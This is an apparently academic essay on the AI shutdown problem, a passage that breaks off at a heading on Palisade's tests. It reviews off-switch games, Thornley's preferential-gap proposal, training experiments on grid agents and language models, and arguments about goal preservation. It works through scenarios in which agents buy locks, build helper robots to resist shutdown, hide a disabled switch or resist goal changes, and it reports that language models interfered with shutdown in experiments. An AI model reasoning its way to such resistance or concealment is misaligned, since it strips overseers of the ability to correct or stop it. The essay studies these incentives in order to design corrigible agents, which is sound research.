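Supporters of Russell's proposal can reply that a robot which has learned what people want no longer needs correcting about that. It might still need correcting about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew its owner's utility perfectly could choose disastrously if it lacked information that she had. The problem is more serious if the robot's learning converges on the wrong answer about what people want, as it does for Carey's faulty robot and the paperclip machine. Further evidence then makes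 the robot more confident without making it right, and it stops being willing to defer while people still need to correct it.

Some uncertainty about a person's goal remains however long a robot observes her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a robot that infers a person's goal by assuming that her actions are the best ones for it. Suppose the robot's owner wants either coffee specifically or any hot drink, and the robot considers these equally likely. If she wants coffee, she must go to the coffee machine. If any hot drink will do, she is equally likely to go to the machine or the kettle. When she goes to the machine, the robot's belief that she specifically wants coffee rises only to 2/3, even if it assumes she never makes a mistake.

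Benavoli and colleagues illustrate another limit with a cook who compares risottos containing different amounts of butter. A robot can learn her ranking from enough comparisons, but not exactly how much more she likes one risotto than another.

Uncertainty doesn't preserve deference if the robot can't reduce it, because a robot that can't learn more acts just as it would with a fixed goal. Lasting uncertainty keeps the robot willing to be switched off only if a person's use of the off switch can convey something the robot could not learn otherwise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty isn't enough in any case, and that the machine must also represent the gaps in people's preferences.

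An agent may also defer to people without being uncertain about its objective. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when he asks. A machine could likewise prefer to continue a task unless someone asks it to stop. For example, a robot might be certain that clearing the papers is worth 10 but subtract 15 for acting against a request. It would stop when asked, since −5 is worse than 0. But it would gain 10 by making sure that nobody could ask, so its objective would also have to penalize preventing requests. Thorstad's own statement of the problem includes this requirement, calling for agents that don't try to prevent shutdown requests.

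### Preference for flexibility

The uncertainty that makes a robot willing to wait also gives it a reason to keep its options open. Economists call this a preference for flexibility. Suppose the owner will want either coffee or tea tomorrow, with equal probability, and getting the right drink is worth 1 to her. A cupboard stocked with both is worth 1 and a cupboard with only one is worth 0.5, so the robot would give up to 0.5 of that value to keep the second drink. If coffee were 90% likely, the robot would choose coffee if it had to pick tonight, but it would still give up to 0.1 to keep the tea.

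Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. For someone with this preference, a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and two sets combined can be better than either alone. Someone who knew what she would want later would gain nothing from combining them, because the set containing her favourite would already be as good as both. Kreps proved that such choices can be understood as those of a person uncertain about her future tastes. With probabilities for those tastes, the value of a set A is

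V(A) = Σ P(s) × max u(x, s),

where s is a possible future taste, P(s) is its probability, and the maximum is over the options x in A.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) later allowed for agents that sometimes prefer to commit themselves by having fewer options, as when a dieter would rather not have cake in the house. Ahn and Sarver describe agents that completely overlook some of their future tastes. A robot that overlooked a possible taste for tea would give tea away, however uncertain it was about everything else.

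Flexibility is worth more to an agent that considers more objectives possible. If the owner might want any of n drinks with equal probability, having them all is worth 1 and having one is worth 1/n. The gain from keeping all the drinks is therefore zero for a robot that knows which one she wants, 0.5 with two possibilities and 0.9 with ten. The same reasoning applies to spare batteries, money, access to other rooms and staying switched on. This incentive comes from the agent's own uncertainty, whereas Gallow's bias towards more choices also appears when the agent knows its goal and only the observer is unsure of it.

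Keeping options open can also protect people. A robot that isn't sure whether its owner cares about her fish has a reason to keep them alive, because it can't bring them back if she turns out to care. It also has a reason to hold on to the sockets, the spare power and its own freedom to move, in case she wants something that requires them. The same motive discourages irreversible damage and encourages hoarding. Which effect matters more depends on how much of the hoard other people need.

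### Who makes the later choice

The off-switch game fits Kreps's formula. Throwing the papers away at once leaves only one outcome possible. Deferring keeps two possible, acting and being off, and the value of that pair is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. But the formula gives 6 whether the owner or the robot makes the later choice, as long as whoever makes it has the missing information.

Russell's side and its critics disagree mainly about whether the robot can get information about its objective without leaving people able to stop it. If it can't, disabling the switch loses that information, and the robot keeps its options open by deferring. If it can, the robot can disable the switch, learn what it needs and make the choice itself, so uncertainty strengthens its drive to stay on. *The Veto Variable* likewise concludes that deference depends on both how information reaches the agent and how accurate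 the agent's uncertainty is.

A robot can learn much of what people want from their messages, purchases and calendars, but it may have to ask when they change their minds or face something new. It can ask without leaving them able to switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues show that in their version of the game, a person has no incentive to lie to a robot that is trying to maximise her utility. If that is right, the robot could expect an honest answer even from an owner who could no longer switch it off. She might stop cooperating if she discovered that it had disabled the switch, which would give the robot a reason to leave the switch alone, but also a reason to hide the change if it did disable it.

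### Assistance games for language models

Researchers have begun to build assistants on these principles. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing the design in advance. PPO, a standard training method, produced assistants that could easily build a known house but struggled to help when the design was unknown. The paper shows that assistance games this complex can still be solved, and it proposes them as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. The approach needs a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant's actions, so an error in that model could mislead the assistant much as the sign error misled Carey's robot.

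*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language-model assistants that talk with a user and may act on the user's behalf. The assistant represents the user's hidden intent in ordinary language and asks a question when the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. In the tests, the assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user it meets, which makes the tests more realistic and informative than ones in which the assistant understands the user perfectly. However, they concern clarifying questions and not shutdown.

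An assistant that asks only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the penalty for asking will stop once it is sure enough of what the user wants. For example, an assistant might be 90% sure which of two files a user wants deleted, where deleting the right one is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. A reliable answer would raise its chance of success by 0.1, so it asks if the penalty per question is 0.05. Once it is 97% sure, an answer would add only 0.03, so it deletes the file without checking.

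## The view that gaps in preferences can keep an agent from resisting shutdown

A preferential gap is different from uncertainty about a goal. The assistant that asked which file to delete was unsure what its user wanted, and a reliable answer would have removed that uncertainty. An agent with a preferential gap can know all about two outcomes and about its own goal and still prefer neither outcome. If it had such a gap between an early shutdown and a late one, it might not interfere with its off switch even when it was certain of its goal.

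### Testing for a gap

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines preferences by an agent's choices. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose it, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. A lack of preference can be a tie, which Thornley calls indifference, or a preferential gap, and adding a biscuit to the coffee, as before, tests which it is. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of one option, however small, creates a preference. If it has a preferential gap, at least one such change does not.

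If you don't care which of two envelopes you get because each holds three dollar bills, adding a fourth bill to one will make you prefer it. But you may have no preference between working as an accountant and working as a clown at certain salaries, and raising the clown's salary by a dollar would not change that.

The test also distinguishes a gap from uncertainty. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and the right drink has a utility of 1. Each drink then has an expected utility of 0.5. If adding a biscuit raises the expected utility of coffee by 0.01, the robot chooses coffee every time. A robot with a gap between the two drinks would still sometimes bring tea.

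### Why an agent without gaps cares about its switch

Suppose a robot collects coins for its owner, and somebody will switch it off either at noon (a short day) or in the evening (a long day). To be useful, it must prefer more coins to fewer on long days. If its preferences have no gaps, it can be indifferent between a short day with one coin and at most one of the long days, say the one with two coins. It then prefers a long day with three coins to the short day, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. It also prefers the short day to a long day with one coin, which gives it a reason to hasten shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving.

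Thornley proves the general version of this, and concludes that a useful agent without gaps will often have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Thorstad lists further conditions of a related theorem by Thornley, including that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Designers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering in itself, but in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) expects this to be hard to do reliably, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, a robot is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its owner, but not if it does so by pleasing her.

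### Changing the odds of shutdown

Thornley proposes instead to train agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. The coin robot would prefer two coins by noon to one, and four by evening to three. But it would have no preference between being shut down at noon and being shut down in the evening, even if the longer day brought a million coins and the shorter day none. People who lack a preference between two options usually form one when the difference becomes large enough, but the robot never would.

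If the robot could pick the time of its shutdown, it would choose at random and delay shutdown some of the time. Thornley replies that capable agents in the real world never face that choice, because shutdown has some probability of happening at each time, whatever they do. Suppose the robot can leave its switch alone or spend one coin on a lock that makes a noon shutdown less likely.

| | Leave the switch alone | Buy the lock |
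|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at noon | 90% | 10% |
| Coins if shutdown comes at noon | 3 | 2 |
| Coins if shutdown comes in the evening | 10 | 9 |
| Expected coins | 3.7 | 8.3 |

A robot that maximises expected coins buys the lock. Thornley's robot leaves the switch alone because, whatever time it is shut down, it would have one coin fewer with the lock. The coin would only buy a better chance of being shut down in the evening instead of at noon, and the robot does not prefer the later shutdown.

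That last step needs an extra principle, because preferences between guaranteed outcomes don't settle preferences between gambles. The principle is that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes prefers not to give something up to shift probability among them. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which free flavour you get. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. He expects training to teach capable agents this principle, since paying for such shifts usually wastes a user's money.

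This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong in other cases. In an example by the decision theorist J. M. Joyce, a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your car. You would rather have kept the $10 whether or not you return to a smashed windscreen. But you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. The argument for not paying fails because you prefer an intact windscreen, whereas the coin robot has no such preference for an evening shutdown.

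The principle gives no verdict when one option is better for an early shutdown and the other for a late one. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule that covers such cases. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X if shutdown comes at time t) > Σ u(Y if shutdown comes at time t),

where the sum runs over the possible times and u is expected utility given that time. The quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the table, leaving the switch alone scores 13 and buying the lock 11. The rule is expected utility with the probabilities of the shutdown times left out, so the agent acts as if it could not affect when it will be shut down.

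Ignoring the probability of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn $1 by honest work or steal $2. Theft brings a 99% chance of immediate shutdown, compared with 1% for work, and the agent will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Work has an expected value of $100 and theft only $3, but the agent steals because theft yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes immediately or later. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

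The argument also assumes that the agent must give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since resisting takes at least some time and energy, but he discusses exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the best site. Installing several separate buttons would guard against this. A harder case is an agent that treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose the coin robot expected 15 coins instead of 9 if the lock held until evening. Buying the lock would then score 2 + 15 = 17, so the robot would buy it. Thornley replies that success with a flimsier lock would be even better evidence of power, so the robot would make only a token effort, which in his example raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. This reply depends on the agent making that inference about flimsier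 locks.

### Tests in small grids

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. A run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. It could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. The agents played 64 runs in a row without being able to remember the earlier ones, and a coin worth c earned a reward of

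λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has made two long runs has its reward multiplied by 0.9 for a third long run and by 1.11 for a short one. The agent does best by varying the length, but it can't remember its earlier runs, so it can only do this by choosing at random.

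The experimenters trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured neutrality by the entropy of an agent's choice between run lengths, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each half the time. The first group scored 0.995, while the ordinary agents scored 0.199 and nearly always pressed the button. Usefulness, the share of the available coins an agent collected given the length of its run, was 0.900 for the first group and 0.936 for the ordinary agents.

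In another grid, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so agents chose the less common length at least about 11% of the time. They trained separate agents for each value and did not improve an option for an agent already trained, so the experiment did not test for a gap, although the result resembles a pass.

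In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and ran the final test on 200 new ones. Neutrality on the new grids was 0.75 with the training method PPO and 0.77 with A2C. These agents were also 11% and 18% more useful there, respectively, than agents trained on coins alone, perhaps because random choice kept them from memorising the training grids.

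These agents still pressed a button that delays shutdown in a large share of runs. The grids had no uncertainty about when a run would end, so they test whether training can produce the random choice, but not whether an agent would refuse to give anything up to change its odds of being shut down.

### Tests on language models

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether training can remove preferences between short and long runs in two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for a short run and for a long one. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both almost never chose the bad options.

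Another 500 prompts resembled the choice about the lock. In these prompts, making a late shutdown more likely raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible shutdown time. Training had not included such gambles.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
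| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The training didn't just make the models more random, since Llama started below 0.5 and fell further. But control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for each time of shutdown, and was nearly indifferent when doing so carried no penalty, as the theory predicts. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so would have helped, so it may have learned a broader habit of leaving shutdown alone. That habit might be safe, but it isn't evidence for Thornley's derivation.

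An average probability of 0.3 is also far from zero. The experimenters took the probabilities from multiple-choice answers instead of watching the models carry out a task. They compared the trained models with the originals, not with models given a different kind of further training.

### Sure losses

Others may be able to exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences, just as they can exploit one with circular preferences. Suppose the robot has a coffee and a biscuit, and has a preference gap between tea and coffee, whether or not the coffee comes with a biscuit. Somebody offers to swap its coffee and biscuit for tea, and then the tea for plain coffee. If the robot decides each swap at random, it has a one in four chance of ending up with plain coffee, which is worse than what it started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself.

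Thornley replies that the agent could make a plan and keep to it, like the resolute chooser in Gallow's games. A robot that remembers giving up a coffee with a biscuit can refuse the plain coffee. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect present choices, but Thornley answers that designers need only be able to train agents to do it. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps in preferences make agents follow plans that are strictly worse than others available to them. Sami Petersen presents theorems against this claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The coffee example supports Thornley and Petersen, since the robot avoids the loss just by remembering what it gave up.

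### Gaps that close over time

Once the robot has swapped its coffee and biscuit for tea, it avoids the loss by reliably keeping the tea when offered plain coffee, although it previously had no preference between tea and plain coffee. A series of choices could close many gaps in this way, an effect Petersen calls "trammelling". Wentworth argues in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. An agent might settle on a plan that ends in the evening and then resist anyone who tried to shut it down at noon.

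In Thornley's later account, the agent has no gaps in its preferences once it is in use. Every option it then meets gives some probability to each time of shutdown, and his rule ranks all such options, as it ranked 13 above 11 for the lock. The gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the odds of shutdown. If the agent follows the rule, this resolves the worry about trammelling, but the rule can give the agent a reason to commit itself in advance.

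In an example that Thornley adapts from Soares and others, an agent is about to receive good or bad news. If the news is good, the agent could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the news arrives, it can build a second robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. Building the robot leaves the agent's earnings at $2 if shutdown comes early and raises its average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 if shutdown comes late, because more of the late shutdowns then follow good news. The agent therefore builds the robot.

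If building costs $1, its score falls from 5.33 to 3.33, below the 4.50 for not interfering, so the agent doesn't build. By the same calculation, building is still worthwhile at any cost below about 42 cents. People would therefore have to keep such commitments expensive. Thornley adds that the agent would choose the cheapest method, which would probably be one that people could see and stop.

### Whether training can produce such preferences

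Wentworth doubts that a single reward number can train a gap into an agent. The reward in the grid experiments gets round this problem because the agent can't see earlier runs, but it produces a gap only in Thornley's sense, where an agent with no preference picks at random. For Wentworth, an agent has no preference if it won't give up either option to get the other. An agent that picks at random might still swap one for the other, so the experiments don't show that training can produce a gap in Wentworth's sense. Thornley avoids Wentworth's definition because some choices don't include an option that the agent already has.

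A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The Shutdown Problem* doubts that developers could give an agent the required preferences. Thornley and colleagues concede that this may be as hard as giving it the right goal, in which case the gaps would be a poor safeguard against a wrong goal. They expect it to be easier, because neutrality is a simple condition and developers can reward it accurately. The length of a run is easier to check than whether an agent has served its owner well. But an agent can still learn something other than neutrality from an accurate reward, as Llama apparently did.

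### Drives other than staying on

The proposal leaves most other instrumental drives unchanged. If the coin robot unplugs the fish tank's heater, it might collect 4 coins instead of 3 before a noon shutdown, or 12 instead of 10 before an evening one. It would then do better whenever shutdown comes, so it unplugs the heater. For the same reason, it would seek money or computing power that helps however long it runs.

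Such an agent still protects itself from damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not been shut down. In his example, a robot can cross a busy road immediately, with an even chance of earning 4 or being wrecked and earning nothing, or it can wait and earn 3 for certain. It waits because 3 is more than the average of 2 from crossing immediately. Its owner would want this, but the same reasoning gives the robot a reason to stop someone from pulling out its power cable without sending the signal.

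The protection does not necessarily extend to other machines the agent builds. In a reply posted with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one author accepts that an agent would create helpers if they were useful enough for each possible time of shutdown, and that the agent's own lack of preference does not guarantee that its helpers would lack one too. Exact copies would share its indifference to the odds of shutdown. Different helpers would probably need separate training, which people could watch for, and the agent would not spend resources to hide that training.

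## Whether an agent has reason to protect a goal that may still change

An owner who dislikes what her robot is doing can switch it off or change its goal. Bostrom expects a capable agent to resist having its goal changed. Gallow finds some support for this expectation even when nobody knows the agent's desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), however, argues that an agent can give up its goal without being irrational.

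### The standard argument

Suppose a robot can deliver one coffee a day, and its goal is to deliver as many as possible over 100 days. On the tenth evening, its owner plans to change its goal to delivering tea. If she does, it will finish with 10 coffees instead of 100. That is a loss of 90 coffees by its current goal, so the robot would give up as many as 89 to prevent the change. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework for advanced AI, still presents this argument much as Bostrom did.

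The robot predicts that its later self will act on whatever goal it has then, but judges the result by the goal it has now. Sometimes the change does no harm by that standard. For example, if a second robot would take over the coffee round, the owner would still get all 100 coffees.

Changing a goal can even be the best way to achieve it. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing either button gives it the goal of pushing the other as often as possible. If the agent lets its goal change each time, five of its first ten pushes will be on the left. It could keep its present goal only by never pushing the left button.

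### Counting the desires that favour keeping

Gallow uses a simple case to examine whether an agent with unknown desires would keep them or change them. In it, a robot will make either coffee or tea at the end of the day. It can keep its present desires and choose then, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose coffee.

If the robot cares only about the drink, half of its possible desires favour coffee. With one of these, it would make coffee whether or not its desires changed, so it is indifferent to the change. The other half favour tea and give it a reason to keep its desires. None give it a reason to prefer the change. A robot that breaks ties at random therefore keeps its desires with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

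The robot might also care about whether its desires change, which gives three possible outcomes: coffee with the old desires, tea with the old desires, and coffee with the new ones. Keeping its desires gives the robot the better of the first two, while changing them gives it the third. If an observer assigns the same probabilities to how much the robot wants each outcome, all six rankings are equally likely. The third outcome ranks first in two of them, so the robot keeps its desires in the other four. With nine drinks to choose from, it would keep them in nine cases out of ten. Gallow himself claims only that the probability of keeping them is more than one half.

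Suppose the robot also thinks it would be equally likely to choose coffee or tea with the new desires. The value of changing its desires is then the average of the values of those two outcomes. If the observer's probabilities follow the same bell curve for every outcome, the chance that the robot keeps its desires rises slightly, to about 70%.

The advantage disappears when keeping the old desires no longer preserves a choice. Suppose the owner will switch the robot off if it refuses the new desires. Refusing then leads only to being off, and accepting leads only to coffee, so each option is better for half of the robot's possible desires.

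Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and expects that in a great many decisions an agent is more likely to preserve its desires than to change them. He says such an agent may also resist shutdown by people who want to change its desires. But he doesn't infer that it would try to eliminate people, because they may help it get what it wants as well as threaten its desires.

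### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence concern means-rationality, because they have to apply to agents with almost any goal. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Once an agent drops a goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to pursue that goal, so Southan and colleagues conclude that dropping a goal is not in itself means-irrational.

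A LessWrong discussion of the paper uses the example of Ronya, whose goal on Monday night is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. There is no cake to eat that night, and she drops the goal before going to bed. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Southan says that Ronya never fails at a goal while she has it. He also says that the name "timing problem" comes from an earlier version of the argument, and that timing is not the real issue.

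He denies only that instrumental rationality *requires* an agent to keep its goal. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. He doesn't predict that agents will drop their goals.

An agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. Gandhi might refuse to become willing to murder because he believes murder is wrong, and someone whose well-being depends on a goal might harm herself by abandoning it. Southan replies that the convergence thesis is also meant to cover agents with no well-being, and that it can't depend on there being moral truths. Joseph Raz goes further in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* and argues that having a goal does not itself provide a reason, although having worthwhile ends can affect what reasons people have. On his view, a robot's goal of delivering coffee would not by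 itself give the robot a reason to keep that goal.

### When the present goal concerns the future

The argument is hardest to accept when an agent already cares about what happens later. A critic on LessWrong adapts an example about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight and never finish unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because at that point she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps her goal.

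Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack a necessary means, as Marian would if she threw away the paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian loses her goal, the wall will stay unpainted, but by then she will no longer want to paint it. The critic answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not the agent later fails at a goal it still has.

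The critic's answer is convincing. If Marian threw away the paint and a neighbour finished the wall, she would get what she wanted but would still have acted irrationally. If she pressed the button and a storm then destroyed the wall, she would fail without having been irrational. So whether her decision on the first day was rational doesn't depend on whether she later fails, or on what she wants by then.

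The remaining disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Another commenter describes a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime. It can choose between two actions that each produce 10 paperclips today, but one of them also changes its goal to making cakes. With ten days left, at 10 paperclips a day, it will make 100 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it doesn't. The commenter concludes that only a machine that ignored the later days would be indifferent between the two actions. Southan replies that an agent could foresee the later days and still treat the missing paperclips as irrelevant, because by then it will no longer want them.

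Someone in the same discussion compares two quantities that an agent might maximise:

Σ V₀(sₜ) and Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is its value by the agent's present goal, and Vₜ is its value by the goal the agent has at time t. An agent that maximises V₀ has a reason to protect its present goal, whereas one that maximises Vₜ has a reason to adopt goals that are easy to achieve. For example, if the second agent has a 95% chance of delivering coffee, it would do better to adopt the goal of staying where it is. Commenters compare this with earlier work by Tom Everitt and others, which also found that the result depends on which goal the agent uses to evaluate the future.

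Southan says his argument is only that dropping a goal dissatisfies nothing, and doesn't concern what maximally satisfies an agent. But suppose an agent acted to minimise failures at goals it still had. Keeping the coffee goal would carry a 5% chance of failure, and dropping it none. The agent would therefore have a reason to drop any goal it might not achieve. Such an agent is possible, but designers would have little use for it.

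People have desires of both kinds. A commenter on the LessWrong post *To what degree do we have goals* would not press a button that removed a desire for peace on earth, but would press one that removed a craving for heroin and consider the problem solved. The timing argument fits the craving better. Another commenter objects that an agent hardly has a goal if it has no desire to see it achieved. The commenter's example is someone who tells the boss that finishing a report is a goal but has no desire to finish it, and so is more or less lying. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and accepts that he needs to say more about how goals relate to desires.

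Southan also finds it plausible that developers will build agents that judge the future by their present values. A commenter gave him several reasons to expect this, including that people are roughly like that and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. But Southan points out that this is a prediction about what people will build, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to hold for rational agents in general. If he is right, the case for goal preservation needs the further assumption that agents will be built this way. Agents whose goals change can still be dangerous, and one commenter refers to work by Dan Hendrycks on how this can happen.

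Thorstad cites the paper as a challenge to the argument from instrumental convergence but doesn't assess it. Work on how people pursue ends over time suggests another reply. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. The Brains Blog post *Rational powers in action III* gives the example of someone who means to bake a cake but keeps listening to something a little longer, until it is too late. No single moment of listening ruins the plan. On this view, a critic could fault Marian's conduct over the two days even if she made no mistake at any moment. But the baker still wants the cake when it becomes too late, while Marian has stopped wanting to paint the wall, so the critic would have to show that her first day's goal still counts on the second. Matthias Haase objects that Tenenbaum's theory suggests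 it is instrumentally irrational to abandon all one's particular ends.

### Filling in a goal and replacing it

Marian's goal is complete before she loses it, but a change to an incomplete goal might supply what is missing. For example, a robot may want to bring its owner the right drink, an outcome it values at 1, but be only 60% sure that she wants coffee rather than tea. An engineer offers to install an instruction that names one drink, and the robot will follow that instruction once it is installed.

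If the engineer names the right drink 90% of the time, the instruction raises the robot's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9. The robot should seek the change, and would give up as much as 0.3 utility to get it. If the engineer always names tea, expected utility falls to 0.4 and the robot has a reason to resist. The same edit to the robot's code can fill in its goal or replace it, depending on whether the instruction reflects what the owner wants.

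The robot has to judge this by its own beliefs. If it were 95% sure she wanted coffee, it would refuse an instruction from an engineer it considered 90% reliable, even if she actually wanted tea.

A robot and its owner may disagree about whether a change completes the robot's goal or replaces it. If the owner first says "keep the coffee hot" and later adds that the robot should also protect her fish, she is supplying something she left out. But the robot's present goal already gives the fish a weight of zero, so judged by that goal, the addition replaces it. The robot then has a reason to resist if protecting the fish would mean less hot coffee.

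An agent has no reason to protect its goal from a change that it expects to make no difference. One commenter on the timing paper imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. It plans to obtain materials first and then make the paperclips. If killing people wouldn't help with the second step, the machine can drop the ban during the first step without expecting to do any worse. Similarly, an owner might be able to add protection for her fish before the robot finds a use for the socket their tank is plugged into. But a robot might also let someone remove a safeguard that it doesn't expect to need.

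An agent has reason to resist the filling of some preferential gaps but not others. A robot with a gap between coffee and tea would choose coffee if given a preference for it, and it already finds coffee acceptable. It would therefore permit the change but give up nothing to get it. Thornley's coin robot, however, has a reason to resist acquiring a preference for being shut down in the evening instead of at noon. With that preference, it would buy the lock and have one coin fewer whenever shutdown comes. By its present preferences, it should therefore resist the change if resisting costs less than one coin.

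An expected change in what an agent pursues can also be part of a goal it already has. A comment on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes an agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards as having a single unchanging goal. The agent's behaviour before the switch could show whether this description is right, though the switch alone could not. Suppose it has spare steel in December 2024 that it could use for either product. If its present goal includes the later paperclips, it has a reason to save some of the steel. If it wants only cups and expects somebody to replace that goal, it has a reason to use all the steel for cups before the new year.

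### Power for a later self

In the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney, the agent's utility function stays fixed while it acts. The agent in Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, but it too has a single set of preferences over whole histories. An agent that expects its goal to change may have less use for the options it keeps open.

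At closing time, going to the hall was better than switching off for two thirds of the robot's possible goals, because it could then choose between the charger and the door. Now suppose anyone who finds the robot in the hall will give it a new goal that sends it to the door. Going to the hall then leads only to the door, which is better than being off for just half of its possible present goals. A robot that ranks the charger first, being off second and the door last would go to the hall if its goal were secure, but will switch itself off if it expects the change.

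If the robot could refuse the new goal without losing anything, going to the hall would again be best for two thirds of goals. Only half of those goals, the ones that rank the charger highest, would give it a reason to refuse, since the others already favour the door. But if the robot's present goal is to settle wherever its owner wants, and the new instruction will tell it where that is, it has a reason to stay on to receive the instruction.

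## Experiments on language models with vague and with clarified instructions

The robot's reasons to stay on or switch itself off depended on its goal and on what it expected to happen to that goal. Experimenters can't inspect a language model's goal directly, but they can change its instructions and see whether it still interferes with attempts to shut it down. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, mostly with models that can run commands on a computer. Many models interfered under some instructions, and researchers disagree about why.

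A model that resists shutdown might be reasoning about means, as does the coffee robot, which can't fetch anything once it is off. Training that rewarded finished work might have given it a habit of finishing tasks, so that it keeps working past obstacles without any reasoning about shutdown. It might be imitating human writing, in which people fight for their lives and fictional computers defend themselves. The instructions might also be ambiguous, leaving the model to guess which of two conflicting requests matters more. Some people suspect that models value survival for its own sake, which would make survival a final goal and not an instrumental drive.

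Experimenters can distinguish between some of these explanations by telling the model that shutdown takes priority over its task, or by asking it to shut down only after finishing the task.

| Explanation | If shutdown takes priority | If the task is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about means | No resistance, once complying is part of the goal | No resistance |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Less resistance, but probably some | No resistance |
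| Imitation of human writing | Depends on how dramatic the scene is | Resistance possible |
| Ambiguous instructions | No resistance | No resistance |
| Survival as a final goal | Resistance, unless obedience matters more | Resistance, unless obedience matters more |

Explaining shutdown avoidance by reasoning about means or by ambiguous instructions leads to the same predictions here, and both explanations can be true of the same model. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that its user cares more about the task than about the shutdown. Suppose also that satisfying the more important request is worth 1 and satisfying only the other is worth 0. Avoiding shutdown then has an expected value of 0.6 and complying 0.4, so the model avoids shutdown. If a clearer instruction lowers the 60% to 5%, the expected value of complying rises to 0.95, and the model complies. The ambiguity affects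 which goal the model acts on, and if that goal is the task, the model avoids shutdown as a means to completing it.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

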